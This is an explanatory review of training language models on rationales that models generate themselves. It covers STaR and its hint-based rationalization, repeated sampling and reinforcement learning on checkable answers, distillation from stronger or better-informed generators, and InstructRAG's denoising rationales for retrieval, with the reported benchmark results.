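# Training models on rationales they generate themselves, and whether stronger generators give better supervision

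## Rationales, generators and learners

A rationale is a text that sets out the reasoning leading to an answer. Since about 2022, researchers have trained language models on rationales written by the models themselves or by other models. They began doing this because rationales were scarce. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *STaR* that paying people to write rationales is expensive, and that nobody can do it for every interesting problem. A computer can produce them cheaply from templates, but only where someone already knows a general method of solution or can hard-code a reasonable rule of thumb.

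### A worked example

One example in *STaR* for CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice dataset of everyday questions, is "Where do you put your grapes just before checking out?" The options are (a) mouth, (b) grocery cart, (c) super market, (d) fruit basket and (e) fruit market. The reference answer is (b). The rationale, paraphrased, is that the answer must be a place that holds groceries before the customer pays, and that a grocery cart fits this best, so the answer is (b).

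A person wrote that rationale. When a model writes the rationales, it is called the generator, and the model that researchers then train on them is called the learner. These terms come from *InstructRAG* (Wei, Chen and Meng, 2024); many other papers say "teacher" and "student". One model can fill both roles, in which case the rationales are self-generated. In *InstructRAG*, both were by default the same Llama 3 model with eight billion parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts.

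There are two ways to use the grape example. In in-context learning, the question, its rationale and its answer go into the prompt before a new question, and the model tends to continue in the same manner. The model's weights don't change, so the effect lasts only while the example is in the prompt. Supervised fine-tuning changes the weights to make the model more likely to produce the target text after a given question. Zelikman and colleagues reported that a prompt with a few rationales usually beats one without them, but usually falls well short of fine-tuning on a large set of bare answers. Fine-tuning on rationales is an attempt to combine the benefits of both.

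Why should written reasoning help a model at all? Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs*, give the example of

$$\frac{(x^2-1)(x+1)}{x^3-x}-\frac{1}{x}$$

at x = π. The expression simplifies to 1, yet GPT-4o and Claude, strong models of that time, never got it right when they had to reply at once. With an instruction to work step by step, such models can factor, cancel and arrive at 1. The explanation these researchers favour is computational: every written step gives the model more computation to spend before it commits itself to an answer.

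### The training objective

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Write x for the question, r for the rationale, y for the answer, θ for the learner's weights and D for the set of training examples. Supervised fine-tuning then looks for the weights that achieve

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,r,y)\sim D}\,\big[\log p_\theta(r, y \mid x)\big]$$

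where the symbol E stands for the average over D. Because the learner writes from left to right, the logarithm breaks up into one term for each token. If z is the rationale followed by the answer, T tokens in all, then

$$\log p_\theta(r,y\mid x)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(z_t\mid x, z_{<t})$$

A term is zero when the learner gives the target token probability 1. It is about −0.1 at probability 0.9 and about −4.6 at probability 0.01.

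Nothing in this sum depends on whether the rationale is true. In its original wording, the grape rationale has 35 words and only three name the answer, so over nine tenths of the text that training makes more probable is reasoning. Suppose the generator had instead written that grapes are a root vegetable, that root vegetables travel in carts, and that the answer is therefore (b). The answer would still be correct, and fine-tuning would raise the probability of the false reasoning with the same weight per token as the rest of the target.

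Researchers who don't want a model to imitate every token equally have to change the training objective. *RASFT* (2026) adapts fine-tuning to what the learner already does. It describes the ordinary objective as "uniform token-level imitation" and objects that an expert's solution is only one possible path. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) trains models to label text as safe or unsafe. A mistake in the final label matters more than a mistake in the reasoning before it, so the method computes a separate loss for each component of the output. *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a model to write an answer, criticize it and revise it. When the initial answer is wrong, the method sets the loss on its tokens to zero, so the model still reads the mistake as context for the criticism but doesn't learn to write it.

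Under the plain objective, the learner does seem to absorb bad reasoning, with limited damage when a moderate share of its training solutions are flawed and much more when a large share are. *Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) tested this on MATH, a set of competition problems. A Gemma model with 27 billion parameters wrote thoroughly flawed solutions, with invented formulas, which were mixed in rising proportions with solutions that reached the right answer. A two-billion-parameter Gemma model was then fine-tuned on each mixture. Its best test accuracy was 23% with no flawed solutions, 18% when a quarter were flawed, 14% at half, 12% at three quarters and 8% when all were flawed. The small model had scored 12% before any fine-tuning, so the wholly flawed set made it worse. Those solutions also ended in wrong answers, which the learner imitated. But wrong answers cannot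 fully explain the drop, because training on the large model's ordinary failed attempts, which also ended in wrong answers, raised the learner's accuracy to as much as 19%.

### What people still supply

The objective requires a question, a rationale and an answer, and people may supply all or only some of them. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, distinguish several kinds of training by which parts people supply. The table adds a case between their last two, in which the model's own most frequent answer replaces the reference answer.

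| Kind of training | Questions | Reference answers | Rationales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on human demonstrations | people | people | people |
| Reinforcement learning with checkable answers | people | people | the model |
| Training on the model's majority answer | people | replaced by a vote among the model's answers | the model |
| Self-play on programming tasks | the model | computed by running code | the model |

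In reinforcement learning (second row), the model makes its own attempts, and training makes those that earn a reward more likely. Here the reward is for matching the reference answer. STaR is close to this row because it fine-tunes a model on those of its own rationales that reach the right answer, but it also starts from a few human-written rationales, ten for CommonsenseQA.

A claim that a method needs no human labels can refer to any of the last three rows. In *DeepSeek-R1*, the company DeepSeek-AI (2025) claimed that reinforcement learning removes the need for "human-labeled reasoning trajectories". This claim covers only rationales, because the reward still depended on checking final answers against known correct ones or running programs against prepared tests. Trained with only this reward and no written rationales to copy, DeepSeek-R1-Zero improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024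 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Its text was hard to read and mixed languages, so for its successor, DeepSeek-R1, the company first collected thousands of examples of reasoning in a more conversational, human style.

In *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), "without labels" means without reference answers. The method samples many answers to a question and rewards those that agree with the most common one. People still wrote the questions, which come from established benchmarks. Zhao and colleagues also remove the need for human-written questions. A single model sets and solves programming tasks, and a Python interpreter determines the correct result. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) likewise has a model pose and solve problems. The paper acknowledges that people still design the prompts and that a model with no outside check can reinforce its own errors.

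Other phrases need the same care. *InstructRAG* claims to need "no additional supervision", which is true compared with ordinary training on the same data, but that data includes a reference answer for each question. A 2026 overview, *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, explicitly allows "self"-improvement to involve teacher models, verifiers and other outside components. And every method in the table starts from a model already trained on a vast amount of human writing. Asking which of the three inputs people supplied is therefore more informative than asking whether a method was "unsupervised".

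### Distillation, and two senses of "stronger"

Distillation means training a learner on what another model, the teacher, produces. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, distinguish two forms. In the first, the learner imitates text the teacher wrote, using the objective above with the teacher's response as the target. In the second, the learner matches the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, which carry more information because they also show which other tokens were nearly as likely. In on-policy distillation, the learner writes the text and the teacher supplies its probabilities at each token, so the learner gets guidance on its own mistakes and not only on the teacher's good solutions.

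A stronger generator is usually pictured as a larger model, but a generator can also be stronger than its learner because it sees information the learner does not. *Unifying distillation and privileged information* (Lopez-Paz, Bottou and colleagues, 2015) describes both cases in one framework. Each training example consists of an ordinary input x, a label y and a further description x\*, which only the teacher sees. In the paper's illustration, x is an image of a biopsy, y records whether the tissue is cancerous, and x\* is an oncologist's written report on the image. The teacher learns to predict y from x\*. It then assigns probabilities to the possible labels, and the learner, which will have only images once it is in use, trains on those probabilities together with the true labels.

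If x\* is the same as x and the teacher is stronger because it is a far more flexible model than the learner, this is ordinary distillation. If x\* contains something extra, even a simple teacher can be worth learning from. The extra material is privileged information, which is available during training but not when the learner is used.

The second arrangement is easy with language models, because the extra information can go into the prompt. A model that sees the grape question with "grocery cart" already marked as correct has an easier task than the same model without the mark. Song and Zheng therefore treat added information as a source of teaching advantage that doesn't require a separate, more capable model. The information doesn't have to come from people either. Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov (2026), in *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation*, build it from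 the consensus among a model's own sampled solutions. However, a generator that already has the answer can work backwards to a justification, and the learner, which won't have the answer, may not be able to reach it by the same reasoning.

Both senses of "stronger", more capable and better informed, apply to rationale generators in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A RAG system fetches documents from a collection, such as Wikipedia, and places them in the prompt before answering a question. This gives the model facts it did not learn in training, but search is imperfect and some of the documents are irrelevant or misleading. In one of the test sets in *InstructRAG*, the five documents fetched for a question included the correct answer only 68.7% of the time. Wei and colleagues therefore ask the generator for a denoising rationale, an explanation of which documents are useful, which are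 not, and how the useful ones lead to the answer. The generator is given the reference answer while it writes. When they replace it with a larger model, that model is also given the answer, so the comparison changes only capability, which is not true of every comparison between generators.

### The two questions

Two questions run through the experiments on model-written rationales: what the generated text adds, and whether a better generator would add more.

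Whether rationales add anything has to be judged against a baseline, and the simplest is training on the answer alone. *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* (2026) uses this baseline in predicting from a patient's health history whether dementia will follow within five years. Some copies of the learner train on the label alone, and others also train on a rationale written by a generator that has seen the true label. The comparison covers 504 configurations, with different amounts of data, learning rates, base models and ways of sampling the output, which guards against mistaking a lucky setting for an effect of the rationales. Human-written reasoning is another possible baseline, and generated text can beat it. In the MATH experiments of Chandra and colleagues, the two-billion-parameter model reached 17% after training on human solutions and 23% after training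 on generated ones. A third baseline is a template rationale, made by rule from a fixed pattern, which helps to separate the value of having some explanation from the value of having a model write it.

Wei and colleagues conclude that rationales provide better supervision when stronger models generate them. Song and Zheng warn that the strongest teacher may not produce the best student, since a learner's limited size and training may prevent it from learning what the teacher provides. In *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) examined separately how useful the teacher's guidance was and how well the learner could absorb it. Their learner solved 28.4% of a set of mathematics problems and their teacher 76.9%. They kept the learner's weights fixed and, as it generated solutions, substituted the teacher's preferred token at about nine tenths of the places where the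 two models disagreed. Accuracy rose to 74.5%, so the teacher's token choices were very useful. When they instead trained the learner on the teacher's probabilities, it came to agree with the teacher at only about 35.5% of the original points of disagreement, and new disagreements appeared elsewhere. Across several pairs of models, closer agreement did not reliably lead to more correct answers.

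## STaR: training on reasoning that reached the right answer

STaR, short for Self-Taught Reasoner, trains a model on its own successful rationales, then uses the trained model to write the next batch. It does not use a stronger model. Zelikman and colleagues published the method in March 2022. To their knowledge, it was the first technique that let a pretrained language model repeatedly improve itself using its own text.

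### The procedure

Besides a pretrained model and the few human-written examples, STaR needs a large set of questions with reference answers, 9,741 of them for CommonsenseQA. Each round has five steps:

1. The model receives the examples followed by a new question, and writes a rationale and an answer. It takes the most probable token at every point (greedy decoding), so each question gets a single attempt.
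2. The answer filter keeps the rationale if its answer matches the reference answer.
3. For each question the model got wrong, the researchers put the correct answer into the prompt as a hint and have the model write another rationale. They call this rationalization. The new rationale has to pass the same filter.
4. They delete the hint from the successful cases, so the training example looks as if the model had found the answer without help.
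5. They fine-tune the original pretrained model on the rationales from both sources. The resulting model writes the rationales for the next round.

In the grape question, the hint is the word "CORRECT" beside "grocery cart". In addition problems, it is the correct sum, placed before the working. The rounds continue until accuracy stops rising. Step 5 returns to the original model each time because training the latest one further would risk overfitting, which means fitting a particular set of texts too closely.

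STaR filters the new rationales by their final answers, and nobody checks the reasoning itself. The method assumes that rationales leading to correct answers are better than those leading to wrong ones, but faulty reasoning can also reach a correct answer.

### The loop as reinforcement learning

Suppose the model earns a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Its expected total reward over the training questions is

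$$J(\theta)=\sum_i \mathbb{E}_{(\hat r,\hat y)\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x_i)}\big[\mathbb{1}(\hat y=y_i)\big]$$

where the hats mark what the model itself wrote and the indicator 𝟙 equals 1 when the two answers agree. For one question, the expectation is a sum over every text the model could write, each text's probability multiplied by its reward. The weights θ affect only the probabilities. Since the gradient of a probability p equals p times the gradient of log p, the sum turns back into an average:

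$$\nabla J(\theta)=\sum_i \mathbb{E}_{(\hat r,\hat y)\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x_i)}\big[\mathbb{1}(\hat y=y_i)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(\hat r,\hat y\mid x_i)\big]$$

Supervised fine-tuning raises this same logarithm, and the indicator multiplies every wrong attempt by zero. Fine-tuning on filtered rationales therefore approximates gradient ascent on this reward. It is only approximate because a single greedy attempt replaces the average, and because the model takes many training steps on rationales that an earlier version of it wrote.

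The formula also shows why the loop stalls. A question the model fails contributes nothing to the gradient, and once the model stops solving new questions, the training set stops growing. Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, point out a milder form of the same weakness. If p(y | x) is the model's total chance of reaching the correct answer by any rationale, the gradient of the expected reward is p(y | x) times the gradient of log p(y | x). Compared with training that maximizes the logarithm, a question the model solves 90% of the time gets a weight of 0.9 and one it solves 1% of the time gets 0.01, so training may in effect neglect the questions the model can't yet solve.

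### Sampling with the answer in view

Rationalization is meant to get the loop moving again. Without a hint, the model draws rationales from p(r | x), the distribution of what it would write given only the question. With the answer also known, the distribution to aim for is, by Bayes' rule,

$$p(r\mid x,y)=\frac{p(r\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,r)}{p(y\mid x)}$$

Conditioning on the correct answer y shifts probability toward rationales that make y likely. Suppose the model is equally likely to write either of two rationales, one that leads to the correct answer 90% of the time and one that does so 10% of the time. A rationale from p(r | x) then leads to the correct answer half the time on average. Under p(r | x, y), the two rationales have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, so the average rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) prove in *ExPO* that conditioning on the correct answer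 never lowers this average.

Sampling from p(r | x, y) is difficult. One way is to sample without a hint and discard every rationale that ends in a wrong answer. The remaining rationales follow the right distribution exactly, but a question the model solves 1% of the time takes about a hundred attempts per usable rationale. Giving the model the answer as a hint takes only one attempt, but the resulting rationale isn't guaranteed to come from this distribution. The model may write something it would hardly ever have written on its own, or it may copy the answer.

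Phan and colleagues found a clear case of this copying when they trained a guide model to write rationales with the answer in view. In one run, the guide's reasoning was nearly what the unaided model would have written, differing by 0.61 nats (a unit for how far two distributions diverge), while the part that states the final answer differed by 42.5 nats. The guide reasoned as before and copied the answer in at the end, rather than reasoning backwards from it.

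Some of STaR's own rationalizations were little better. GPT-J, the model used in those experiments, first gave a wrong answer to a question about what would easily hide a snake. Given the hint "thick forest", it wrote that the answer must be something that would hide a snake and that the answer was thick forest. Zelikman and colleagues say that such arguments resemble template-matching more than reasoning.

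The problem also occurs with models newer than those of 2022. *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models* (2026) still uses rationalization, and its first attempts often produced rationales saying, in effect, that the answer was correct because it had been provided. The paper addressed this with a more detailed prompt and a second filter, in which a language model judge kept only rationales that read like independent analysis.

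### Results with GPT-J

Zelikman and colleagues chose GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, because its weights and training code were public and it was large enough to write passable rationales. The table gives GPT-J's accuracy in percent.

| Model and training | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, example rationales in the prompt | 36.6 | 3.1 |
| GPT-J, fine-tuned on answers alone | 60.0 | 5.8 |
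| GPT-J, STaR without rationalization | 68.8 | 10.1 |
| GPT-J, STaR with rationalization | 72.5 | 10.7 |
| GPT-3 (about 30 times larger), fine-tuned on answers alone | 73.0 | not reported |

On CommonsenseQA, training on the generated rationales gave accuracy 8.8 points higher than training on bare answers, even though the filter left only 69.7% of the training questions. Rationalization added another 3.7 points and brought GPT-J within half a point of GPT-3. That gap is about six of the 1,221 questions in the development set, and the STaR figures are the best the researchers saw on that set.

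These figures come from runs that also included the ten example rationales before each question during fine-tuning. When the researchers left the examples out, STaR reached 60.9% without rationalization, hardly more than training on answers alone, and 69.9% with it. Rationalization therefore added nine points when the examples were absent, but under four when they were present.

On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, STaR scored nearly twice as high as answer-only training, but the answer-only score was very low. Rationalization barely helped. Even when given the answer as a hint, GPT-J seldom wrote a calculation that reached it, and only 0.5% of the training questions (about 37 of 7,473) were added to the final training set this way.

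For addition, the model wrote out each column with its carry digit before giving the sum. After 16 rounds on numbers of up to five digits, it was right 89.5% of the time, compared with 76.3% for a model trained on 10,000 sums without intermediate steps. Rationalization visibly sped up learning here. Accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1% to 32% in one round, and the model learned several lengths at once, whereas without hints it generally had to master sums of one length before it improved on the next.

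Zelikman and colleagues also asked 20 crowdworkers to rank rationales for CommonsenseQA questions that GPT-J had answered correctly both before and after training. The workers were 30% more likely to rank the trained model's rationale above the untrained model's, and 74% more likely to prefer it to a human-written one. The human rationales were a weak baseline, because they came from a crowdsourced collection with many careless entries. In one version, a single sentence about rivers and valleys appears more than 400 times.

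### What the starting model must be able to do

GPT-2, an older and smaller model, could not start the loop even on addition. Zelikman and colleagues conclude that a model's accuracy with example rationales in the prompt has to be above chance before the first round. That accuracy can still be low, since GPT-J began with almost no correct sums beyond a single digit. But some attempts have to succeed, with or without the hint, or there is nothing to train on. On tasks where lucky guesses are common, the training set fills up with poor rationales. About half of all attempts at yes-or-no questions, for example, pass the filter whatever the reasoning.

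An alternative to hints is to sample more answers to each question at a higher temperature, which makes the model more likely to pick less probable tokens. At temperatures of 0.5 and 0.7, GPT-J did worse than with greedy decoding and no rationalization. According to the researchers, this is because random sampling produces many more correct answers with incorrect reasoning. On the addition task, the model's written steps gradually became nonsense and it stopped improving. Drawing ten samples also takes about ten times as long as drawing one.

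These are findings about a six-billion-parameter model of 2021, and the one on temperature did not hold for stronger generators.

### Repeated sampling

*Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) used the approach that had failed with GPT-J. Its method, ReST-EM, samples from Google's PaLM 2 models at a temperature of 0.7, drawing 32 solutions to each problem in MATH and 64 programs for each task in APPS, a set of coding exercises. It keeps up to ten correct ones per problem, fine-tunes the original model on them, and repeats.

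The "EM" stands for expectation-maximization, a standard statistical procedure for fitting a model when part of the data, here the solution, is missing. The expectation step estimates which solutions are probable given that the answer is correct, by sampling solutions and discarding those with wrong answers. The maximization step trains the model to produce the solutions that remain. In terms of the formula above, ReST-EM does all the computation needed to sample from p(r | x, y) without the hint. In preliminary experiments, Singh and colleagues found that rationalization substantially increased the number of solutions with a correct answer but incorrect reasoning. *AdaSTaR* (2025) notes that several later variants of STaR also draw more samples and omit rationalization.

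Accuracy on MATH rose by 5.94 points for a smaller PaLM 2 and by 6.34 for a larger one. Repeated rounds helped on MATH, where the larger model reached 41.9% after three rounds, compared with 40.3% after a single round with three times as many solutions per problem. On APPS, which has only 2,342 training problems, a second round lowered test accuracy, probably because the model overfit.

Singh and colleagues trained a model on about 5,000 MATH questions, with one solution to each written either by a person or by the model. The model's solutions gave better results, and they suggest this may be because generated text is closer to what the learner would write anyway. They also found that the smaller PaLM 2 model improved more when trained on the larger one's solutions than on its own. They think this is probably because the larger model had solved more of the questions, which gave the smaller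 one more to learn from. If so, the result is little evidence of whether the larger model explains any given problem better.

Phan and colleagues, who also used PaLM 2, suggest that random sampling worked for PaLM 2 and not for GPT-J because a more capable model is more likely to write good rationales from the start. STaR did poorly in their own comparison, in which they kept the model's weights fixed and trained only a sequence of vectors placed in front of the question. On GSM8K, STaR reached 53.5%, compared with 58.6% for training on human rationales and 77.9% for training on the correct rationales among four random samples. On 27 harder tasks with about 150 training questions each, STaR averaged 62.0%, while training on answers alone averaged 70.4%. Greedy decoding appears to have caused STaR's poor results. The model memorized one rationale for each question it could solve, repeated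 it in the next round, and never produced a valid rationale for a fifth of the GSM8K training questions.

### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

Full reinforcement learning is similar to ReST-EM, but it samples continually from the newest version of the model rather than collecting a large batch of rationales before each round of training, and it also learns from failures. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes reinforcement learning as a standard approach to improving reasoning where a program can check the answer. In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used algorithm, the model makes several attempts at a question, and each attempt's weight depends on how its reward compares with the group's average. Training makes attempts above the average more likely and those below it less likely.

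If every attempt fails, every reward equals the average and all the weights are zero, so training stalls as it does in STaR. Better models still stall, but on harder questions. *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026) observes that there may be no correct attempts at all on olympiad-level problems.

Zhou and colleagues brought rationalization back for this situation, though they arrived at the idea independently and noticed the resemblance to STaR only later. Their method has the model explain the correct answer and adds a fine-tuning term on that explanation to the GRPO objective. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and their hardest test was level 5, the top difficulty in MATH. With four attempts per question, the model trained by plain GRPO solved 2% of these problems. Adding expert-written solutions to the training raised this to 12%, and adding the model's own explanations instead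 raised it to 23%. The untrained model solved only 9% even with 128 attempts, so training did more than make existing successes more frequent. Zhou and colleagues attribute the advantage over expert solutions to the much higher probability the learner assigns to its own explanations.

Other recent evidence on hints is less favourable. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* warns that a hint can produce successes that depend on it and transfer poorly to the question alone. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *HEAL*, use answer hints to obtain solutions to problems that a 32-billion-parameter generator could not solve, then discard the fifth of those solutions that look most like shortcuts. Without that filter, their learner's accuracy on the 2024 AIME fell from 54.0% to 42.1%. The value of rationalization seems to depend heavily on how its output is filtered before training.

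### STaR as a baseline in 2026

The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) still calls the STaR recipe the "backbone" of self-training for reasoning, but the original version is now a baseline that newer methods usually beat.

Zhang and colleagues applied STaR to three recent models and averaged the results over five mathematics and science tests. Qwen2.5-14B improved from 40.6% to 43.7%, Qwen3-4B from 25.1% to 28.3%, and a small Gemma 4 model from 60.9% to 62.0%. Training on correct solutions from the 32-billion-parameter generator raised the same models to 49.3%, 35.2% and 63.1%. The stronger generator gave better results each time, but it also had 30 attempts at every problem, so capability was not the only difference. In visual reasoning, *Through the Lens of Contrast* (2026) reports that STaR raised scores by about three points on each of two visual hallucination tests, lowered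 them on two tests of mathematics with images, and lowered the average over six tests by 0.1 points.

Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2026) give the fullest comparison in *Better, Faster*. They first fine-tuned small Qwen2.5 models on about 1,000 rationales from DeepSeek-R1, then trained the models on their own rationales for the remaining questions. The table shows accuracy in percent for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. MedQA consists of medical exam questions.

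| Further training | MedQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.1 | 64.0 |
| STaR, three rounds | 38.5 | 72.0 |
| ReST-EM, three rounds | 45.5 | 75.1 |
| GRPO | 46.3 | 73.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1's rationales for all questions | 46.6 | 71.6 |

STaR did well on the word problems but barely helped on the medical questions. After STaR training, the three- and seven-billion-parameter models scored slightly below their starting points on MedQA. ReST-EM's ten samples per question made up most of the difference for the smallest model. Zhong and colleagues also tried using the reference answer to guide the model towards more correct solutions, much as rationalization does. After one round, this scored 41.6% on MedQA, the same as ReST-EM without that guidance.

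In the last row of the table, a far stronger generator, DeepSeek-R1, wrote all the rationales. At all three model sizes, training on them gave better results than ReST-EM on MedQA and worse results on GSM8K. The amounts of text differ because ReST-EM used several of the model's own solutions per question, about 54,000 on average in the final round, compared with 8,100 from DeepSeek-R1. The split between the two tasks still suggests a limit to self-generated rationales. A small model can find a valid solution to a word problem if it tries often enough, but more attempts are unlikely to supply a medical fact it never learned.

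## InstructRAG: rationales that sort useful documents from noise

A retrieved document can give a model a fact it never learned, which more attempts cannot do. But search also returns text that doesn't help. *NOVA* (2026) distinguishes passages with almost no connection to the question, passages on the right subject that lack the needed evidence, and passages that support a wrong answer with specific, plausible information.

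A misleading passage can override what a model already knows. *RAG-Stress* (2026) measures how often a system that answers correctly without documents switches to a wrong answer when given a document that supports it. Across fifteen systems, such switches were 10.9 to 13.5 percentage points more common under strict instructions about which source takes priority than under softer ones. Ordinary search results can also lower accuracy. When Wei and colleagues added retrieved documents to the prompt on 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions combine facts from several articles, accuracy fell from 45.6% to 43.4% for Llama 3 8B and from 57.5% to 51.2% for Llama 3 70B. The ten documents retrieved for each question contained the answer for only 40.7% of questions.

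The usual remedy is to fine-tune the model on questions, their retrieved documents and the reference answers. The training data then includes noisy documents, but the target is only the answer, so it doesn't show which document the answer came from or why the others were no use. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, the smaller Llama 3 scored 62.3% with retrieved documents and no training, but only 61.0% after this fine-tuning.

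### Making and using the rationales

InstructRAG, published in June 2024, replaces the bare answer with a denoising rationale. Take an invented question: "In what year did the Kestrel Point lighthouse first shine?" The search returns three documents:

1. *Kestrel Point Lighthouse*: Building work began in 1871, and the keeper first lit the lamp in March 1874.
2. *Kestrel Island Lighthouse*: The light first shone in 1869 and has guided ships past the reef ever since.
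3. *Common kestrel*: This small falcon hovers over open ground while it hunts.

The reference answer is 1874. Document 2 describes a different lighthouse, but it is misleading because its wording is closer to the question than Document 1's. In ordinary fine-tuning, the training target would be only "1874".

In the first step, the generator gets the question, the documents and the reference answer, and writes the rationale. If none of the documents supports the answer, the prompt tells it to explain the answer from its own knowledge. A further instruction depends on the dataset, such as a warning that the question may have several correct answers. A good rationale for the lighthouse would be:

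> Document 1 is useful. It says the keeper at Kestrel Point first lit the lamp in March 1874; 1871 is only the year building began. Document 2 gives 1869, but for a different lighthouse, on Kestrel Island. Document 3 is about a bird. The Kestrel Point lighthouse was therefore first lit in 1874.

In the second step, the learner gets only the question and the documents, and must write such a rationale itself. It can learn to do this from examples in the prompt or by fine-tuning. For in-context learning, the researchers pick two training questions at random and show them with their rationales. To save memory, they leave out the documents that belong to those examples, so the learner sees a verdict on Document 2 without seeing the document, but it can still pick up how to sort documents.

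Fine-tuning uses the same objective as for other rationales, with the documents added to the question. The objective has no separate term for the answer because the rationale already includes it. Wei and colleagues gave the model trained on rationales the same prompt as the model trained on bare answers. The two models differ only in the text they learned to write and, slightly, in their learning rates.

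In STaR's terms, this is rationalization for every question, in a single round and without an answer filter. The researchers did check whether each rationale contained the reference answer as a string. When at least one retrieved document contained the answer, 98% of the rationales did too. Over all training questions, the figure was 89%, because some questions had no relevant documents. The researchers left filtering to future work, so the 11% of rationales without the reference answer stayed in the training data.

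Another risk is that fine-tuning trains the learner to state facts from memory that it never learned. This can happen when no document is relevant to the question and the generator has the answer only because its prompt includes it.

### Results with Llama 3

The table gives scores in percent for the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3. Natural Questions and TriviaQA contain general factual questions, and ASQA contains ambiguous questions that need longer answers covering each interpretation.

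| Method | PopQA | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | 2WikiMultiHopQA | ASQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 22.8 | 69.4 | 46.6 | 45.6 | 30.6 |
| Documents, no training | 62.3 | 71.4 | 56.8 | 43.4 | 40.0 |
| Two examples with bare answers | 63.1 | 74.2 | 60.1 | 45.3 | 42.6 |
| Two examples with rationales | 64.2 | 76.8 | 62.1 | 50.4 | 44.7 |
| Fine-tuning on bare answers | 61.0 | 73.9 | 56.6 | 56.1 | 43.8 |
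| Self-RAG | 55.8 | 71.4 | 42.8 | 32.9 | 36.9 |
| RetRobust | 56.5 | 71.5 | 54.2 | 54.7 | 40.5 |
| Fine-tuning on rationales | 66.2 | 78.5 | 65.7 | 57.2 | 47.6 |

Fine-tuning on rationales gave the best score on every benchmark. It beat fine-tuning on answers alone by between 1.1 points (2WikiMultiHopQA) and 9.1 points (Natural Questions). Putting two rationales in the prompt, without changing the weights, also beat fine-tuning on answers alone in four of the five comparisons.

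Self-RAG and RetRobust are earlier methods for handling noisy documents. Self-RAG trains a model to write special tokens that control when it retrieves and how it judges the results. RetRobust trains on a mixture of relevant and irrelevant passages. Both originally used Llama 2, and Wei and colleagues retrained them on Llama 3 after an extensive hyperparameter search. Both still scored below ordinary fine-tuning on every benchmark, so beating them is weak evidence for rationales. Wei and colleagues suspect that Self-RAG scored poorly because it needs GPT-4 to write its special tokens, and they did not allow such outside help on the benchmarks' own training data. Self-RAG kept a small advantage in citation precision on ASQA, 69.7% to 65.7%.

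The researchers also varied the number of documents. A longer list is more likely to include the answer, but a smaller share of it is relevant. As the list grew, the baselines improved less or got worse, while both versions of InstructRAG kept improving. Adding more examples to the prompt also kept helping when the examples included rationales, but when they included only answers, one example worked best. Examples didn't help a model already fine-tuned on rationales, and sometimes hurt it. They cut its ASQA score from 47.6% to 44.7%, probably because its training prompts contained no examples.

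The skill also transferred between question sets. Oddly, the untrained model did substantially better on PopQA with examples from ASQA in the prompt than with examples from PopQA itself. Wei and colleagues suggest that ASQA's long answers, which address a question from several angles, work as demonstrations of reasoning.

They then tested the model fine-tuned on PopQA on HumanEval, a programming benchmark. It solved 60.4% of the problems on the first attempt without retrieved material and 64.6% with it, compared with 58.5% and 59.8% for the original Llama 3. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the fine-tuned model solved about three more without retrieval and eight more with it. It also tended to write more comments explaining the design of its code, which the researchers think made the code more accurate. They did not test a model fine-tuned on answers alone, so the results don't show whether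 the rationales caused the improvement.

### How the scoring rule affects the gap

On the four benchmarks other than ASQA, an output counts as correct if it contains a reference answer anywhere. This favours long outputs, as Wei and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the reference answer is 1874. A model that writes that Document 1 gives 1874 and Document 2 gives 1869, then wrongly settles on 1869, is still marked correct, while a model that writes only "1869" is marked wrong. String matching also rejects correct answers worded differently from the reference, such as "Donald Trump" for "Donald J. Trump", and a short output has fewer chances to include the expected wording.

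The researchers therefore had GPT-4o judge the outputs on Natural Questions.

| Method | String match | GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Documents, no training | 56.8 | 64.5 |
| Two examples with rationales | 62.1 | 67.6 |
| Fine-tuning on bare answers | 56.6 | 65.1 |
| Fine-tuning on rationales | 65.7 | 69.7 |

When the judge scores the answers, the advantage of fine-tuning on rationales shrinks from 9.1 points to 4.6. The remaining gap is about 166 of the 3,610 test questions, too many to be due to chance, but roughly half of the original advantage came from the scoring method. The researchers report no such check for the other four benchmarks. If the scoring method matters as much there, the 1.1-point gain on 2WikiMultiHopQA could easily disappear.

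### Do stronger models still need special training?

These scores are dated, since Llama 3 came out in April 2024. Its 70-billion-parameter version already answered 80.6% of TriviaQA questions correctly without any documents, and Wei and colleagues suspect that test questions had leaked into its training data.

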